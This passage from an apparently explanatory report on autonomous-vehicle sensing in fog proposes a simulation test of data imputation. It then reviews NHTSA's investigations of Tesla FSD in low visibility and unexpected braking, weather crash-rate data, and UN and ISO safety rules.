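| Version | Gaps in the data | Input to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | None | Measurements |
| Unrepaired | Left empty | Surviving measurements |
| Slow | Left empty | Surviving measurements and a speed limit based on sight distance |
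| Imputed | Filled | Estimates that look like measurements |
| Imputed, individual uncertainty | Filled | Estimates, each with its own stated error |
| Imputed, uniform uncertainty | Filled | Estimates, all with the same average error |

If the imputed version has fewer collisions than the unrepaired one, imputation makes driving safer. The version with individual uncertainty must then have fewer collisions than both the plain imputed version and the one with uniform uncertainty. The second comparison is needed because any added uncertainty makes the planner more cautious, which can prevent collisions even if the estimates are poor. The slow version is also included to check for the effect of caution. If a speed limit alone prevents as many collisions at the same average speed, imputation is unnecessary. All versions should use a detector trained on foggy scans, since that training may well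 be the easier remedy.

The test scenarios should include obstacles that imputation tends to erase, such as a mattress on the road or a pedestrian in dark clothes who has never produced a return. The results should list collisions, impact speeds, unnecessary hard braking, and time lost, separately for thick and thin fog. Some of the fog should come from a model not used in training.

The number of runs required is a practical obstacle. If 1.5% of ordinary drives end in a preventable collision, roughly the upper end of the range in *Check Your Blind Spots*, a test needs about 3,100 runs per version to have an 80% chance of a significant result when a method halves that rate. Scenarios designed to be dangerous need far fewer. At a collision rate of 60%, close to that of UniAD in NeuroNCAP, about 390 runs per version are enough to show a drop to 50%. But ordinary drives are still necessary,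 because only they show how often the car brakes for nonexistent objects introduced by its own software.

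## What crashes, investigations and regulations show

Simulated tests cannot show how often degraded sensing injures people on real roads. The most detailed public record comes from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone, so there are no lidar or radar data to impute. The investigation concerns the step before imputation, flagging, and examines whether the software detected that its cameras were impaired and warned the driver in time.

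### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD engaged when it entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

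By 18 March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. That day NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that this stage usually takes up to 18 months and ends with NHTSA either closing the case or pushing for a recall.

Tesla has had software for detecting degraded camera images since it began dropping radar in 2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's files also showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

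Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is a weak claim because an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had received the update. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original and the updated software, and it is examining six more incidents that may be related.

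Nine is probably an undercount, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate, since nobody has published how far these cars drive in fog or how often the software flags it correctly. The record is therefore not enough to determine whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver. The crashes do show that flagging can fail in cars already on the road, in conditions as ordinary as low sun.

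A person behind the wheel can usually see fog or glare too, so each of these crashes involved a human lapse as well as a software one. NHTSA suspects that the drivers may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driverless car would have no one behind the wheel to intervene.

### The seconds before an alert

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One of them asks for the length of each delay between the first sign of poor visibility and the moment FSD hands over control:

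- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to the alert
- from the alert to disengagement

An invented example shows why the delays matter. A car enters a fog bank at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres per second, and a stationary car is 150 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert, the car travels another 45 metres before braking. The alert therefore has to come within one second, or 30 metres, of the car entering the fog. If it comes after more than 3.5 seconds, the car hits the obstacle before the driver brakes.

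NHTSA also wants to know how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, smoke, glare and fog of a stated density. A planner would need the same figures to match the vehicle's speed to its sight distance.

Other requests concern the trade-off between missed and false warnings. NHTSA asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, the numbers of correct and false detections, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

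False alarms are hard to avoid when poor visibility is rare. Suppose the cameras are degraded in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and the software flags 90% of those minutes but also 5% of the clear ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. A company might soften an alert for that reason, although drivers could then miss correct alerts more easily. It is unknown whether Tesla did this.

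NHTSA didn't ask about calibration in any of its 24 requests. Counts of correct and false detections at one threshold give the precision and recall, but they can't show whether the software is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 90%. To check that, NHTSA would need the confidence values and the actual visibility.

After Tesla asked for more time, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the requests, including those about alert thresholds and false braking, from 12 August to 23 September. The deadline for the questions about delays remained 12 August. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears not to have closed the case or announced a recall.

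### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In one request, NHTSA asks for the emails, test records and data behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla handed over earlier in the investigation, because it appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that it almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. That is a guess based on the document's title, and Electrek is openly critical of Tesla.

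The same article quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the decision to remove radar. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed at the time. He said ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise", so adding it would make the car less safe. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar has been widely available for years.

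Musk's argument has some support. Radar does produce ghost targets and clutter, and in Bijelic and colleagues' dense-fog test, simple fusion of all sensors did worse than the camera alone. But fusion that weighted the sensors by entropy did better than the camera. A noisy second sensor does harm when the software doesn't account for its noise, which is a reason to estimate its uncertainty, but not necessarily to remove the sensor.

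Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera system. This may well help with glare, where much of the problem is too much light, but fog scatters the light from an object before it reaches the lens. At twice the visibility distance, only 0.25% of an object's contrast is left, and more precise counting can recover only a limited amount of the lost detail.

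Later software may perform better than the versions in the nine crashes. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes from August, lists an upgrade to the vision network for "rare and low-visibility scenarios" but gives no test results. Version 15 came out in November, and Tesla claimed a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla did not say what it was comparing with.

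Version 15 also adds a display that generates a picture of the surrounding street in real time. If the picture looked just as sharp in fog, the supervising driver could not distinguish measured detail from imputed detail, just as a planner cannot when imputed points are unlabelled.

### Braking for nothing

A system that readily discounts its sensor data, or fills gaps with possible obstacles, will sometimes brake when nothing is there. NHTSA has also investigated this error. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports that, by February 2022, the agency had received 354 complaints in nine months about Teslas that suddenly slowed down on the highway with driver assistance engaged. The inquiry eventually covered 695,000 cars.

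NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It announced the decision on 2 July, the day it sent the 24 requests about visibility. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 miles an hour (16 to 32 kilometres an hour) within one to three seconds. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA adds that closing the inquiry does not rule out a defect.

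| | Poor visibility | Unexpected braking |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the inquiry | Crash reports | Drivers' complaints |
| Cars covered | 3.2 million | 695,000 |
| Incidents | 9 | About 25,900 |
| Crashes | 9 | 0 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Typical conditions | Glare, fog, dust | Often sunshine with shadows on the road |
| Status in December 2026 | Apparently still open | Closed |

The contrast fits the simulated result that removing a real vehicle from the planner's input is worse than adding a false one. But the other rows need to be read alongside the first two, because the visibility inquiry started from crash reports and so includes only crashes. Cars may have failed to detect fog thousands of times without hitting anything, and those cases would not appear in the table.

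The low-hazard finding also depends on the conditions. If a car loses 32 kilometres an hour over three seconds and the driver behind does not react, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. At 110 kilometres an hour, a driver who keeps a two-second distance is 61 metres behind and can see the car ahead slow down in sunshine, but could not see it at all in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. A driverless car also has nobody to press the accelerator when it slows down.

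Stopping completely is more dangerous than slowing down. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two fatal US crashes involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops. The cars may have stopped because of a false detection, a fallback manoeuvre or something unrelated to sensing, so the crashes show only that stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous.

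The braking inquiry also bears on the dispute about radar. NHTSA found that some of the data on unexpected braking coincided with Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and the rise in complaints began that November. If radar had been the main source of false alarms, removing it should have reduced them. The rise is weak evidence against radar being the main source, because Tesla changed the software at the same time and news coverage also prompted complaints.

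### Crash rates by weather

Investigations like these examine individual failures. To find out whether automated vehicles handle fog worse than human drivers do, researchers would have to compare crash rates, and the data for that are poor.

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. Vehicles with automated driving systems were generally safer, but their odds of a crash were about twice as high as for human-driven vehicles in turns and about five times as high at dawn and dusk. Changing light is a plausible reason for the higher odds at dawn and dusk, though crash records don't show what the sensors registered.

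A study that starts from crashes cannot measure how much each group drove in each kind of weather, and this is a serious gap when operators avoid bad weather. Take some invented figures:

| | Share of distance driven in fog | Share of crashes in fog | Crash rate in fog, relative to the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Robotaxis | 0.5% | 1% | 2 times |

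Fog appears in far fewer of the robotaxis' crashes but raises their crash rate more, so comparing only the middle column would make fog's effect look smaller.

US companies must report certain crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles to NHTSA, and seven of the nine crashes in the visibility case are listed under such reports. The reports do not include the distance driven in the same conditions. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather, so even a full answer would not be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog.

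The distances needed are also large. If human drivers crashed once every 500,000 kilometres in fog (another invented figure), a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 million kilometres in fog without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often. If 1% of its driving were in fog, that would take about 150 million kilometres in total. The distance would be far greater for deaths, which are much rarer than crashes.

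### When operators stop driving

Companies that run driverless vehicles can avoid some of these problems by keeping the vehicles off the road in difficult conditions. Aurora, a US developer of automated trucks, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, at first only by day and in good weather. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 during a flash flood warning.

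A limit of this kind requires a good measurement of the weather, but not an estimate for any single reading. Forecasts and airport weather stations will not detect that one street is foggy and the next is clear. In 2021, Waymo described using the sensors on its cars to measure fog as they drive around San Francisco. A fleet operator can then keep other cars away from a foggy street, although the first car to arrive still has to handle the fog by itself.

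In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on a San Francisco street and blocked traffic, but did not hit anyone. Stopping may have been the right choice on a quiet street, but on a motorway in the same fog it could have caused the kind of rear-end collision discussed in the previous section.

Suspending service is an extreme real-world version of the "slow" option in the experiment proposed there. It prevents collisions by cancelling the trip. To be commercially worthwhile, imputation would have to let vehicles keep driving in weather that now stops them, without raising the risk. Operators would be well placed to test this, since they have recordings made near their weather limits and know which trips they cancelled.

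### What the rules require

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. The evidence on FSD therefore comes from an investigation after the crashes. Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and the driver may look away until the system signals them to take over. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour and now allows up to 130. For a top speed of 60, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The system also needs strategies to detect weather that shortens this range and to compensate for it, such as staying off, returning control to the driver or slowing down.

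The figure of 46 metres is reasonable. With half a second of delay, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 43 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gentle deceleration that the regulation intends for a fallback stop. But weather can easily reduce a lidar's range below 46 metres. In dense fog, the lidars in the fog chamber could not reach even 25 metres. A car that depended on such a lidar would have to recognise that its range had roughly halved, and this step failed in the Tesla crashes.

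Handing control to the driver also takes time. If the driver does not respond, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds after requesting a takeover before it starts a fallback stop. At 60 kilometres an hour, it covers 167 metres in that time. The regulation lets a car start the stop immediately after a severe failure, but fog is not a lidar failure, so the car should slow down while it waits.

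FSD (Supervised) belongs to the category covered by UN Regulation 171, in which the system steers and brakes but the driver stays responsible. A late warning from such a system is a failure to support the driver, whereas under Regulation 157 the car is supposed to be driving itself when the warning comes.

The UN's vehicle forum has also drawn up a regulation for automated driving systems that is not limited to motorways. It relies less on fixed numbers such as the 46 metres. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough in the conditions it is designed for (its operational design domain). Authorities assess that argument, test the vehicle and require reports once it is in use.

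The standard ISO 21448 describes how to find hazards that arise even when equipment works as designed. Engineers look for a performance limit, such as a lidar's short range in fog, and for the conditions that turn it into a hazard, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat 30 metres ahead. They then sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They aim to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion set in advance.

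The three UN regulations and ISO 21448 cover what the vehicle does, or how the manufacturer argues that it is safe, and leave the internal design to the manufacturer. None of them appears to require calibrated uncertainty for individual readings or to have specific rules for imputed data. A manufacturer could comply by using well-calibrated estimates, by setting a simple speed limit for fog, or by switching the system off when visibility drops.

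These rules would still cover imputation indirectly. If a network fills a gap with road where a child is sitting, that is a performance limit under ISO 21448, and the manufacturer is supposed to look for it. Imputed points should not count towards the detection range of a car approved under Regulation 157. But the regulation has no explicit rule on this, and an inspector who receives only the finished object list could not check it without the labels of origin proposed earlier.
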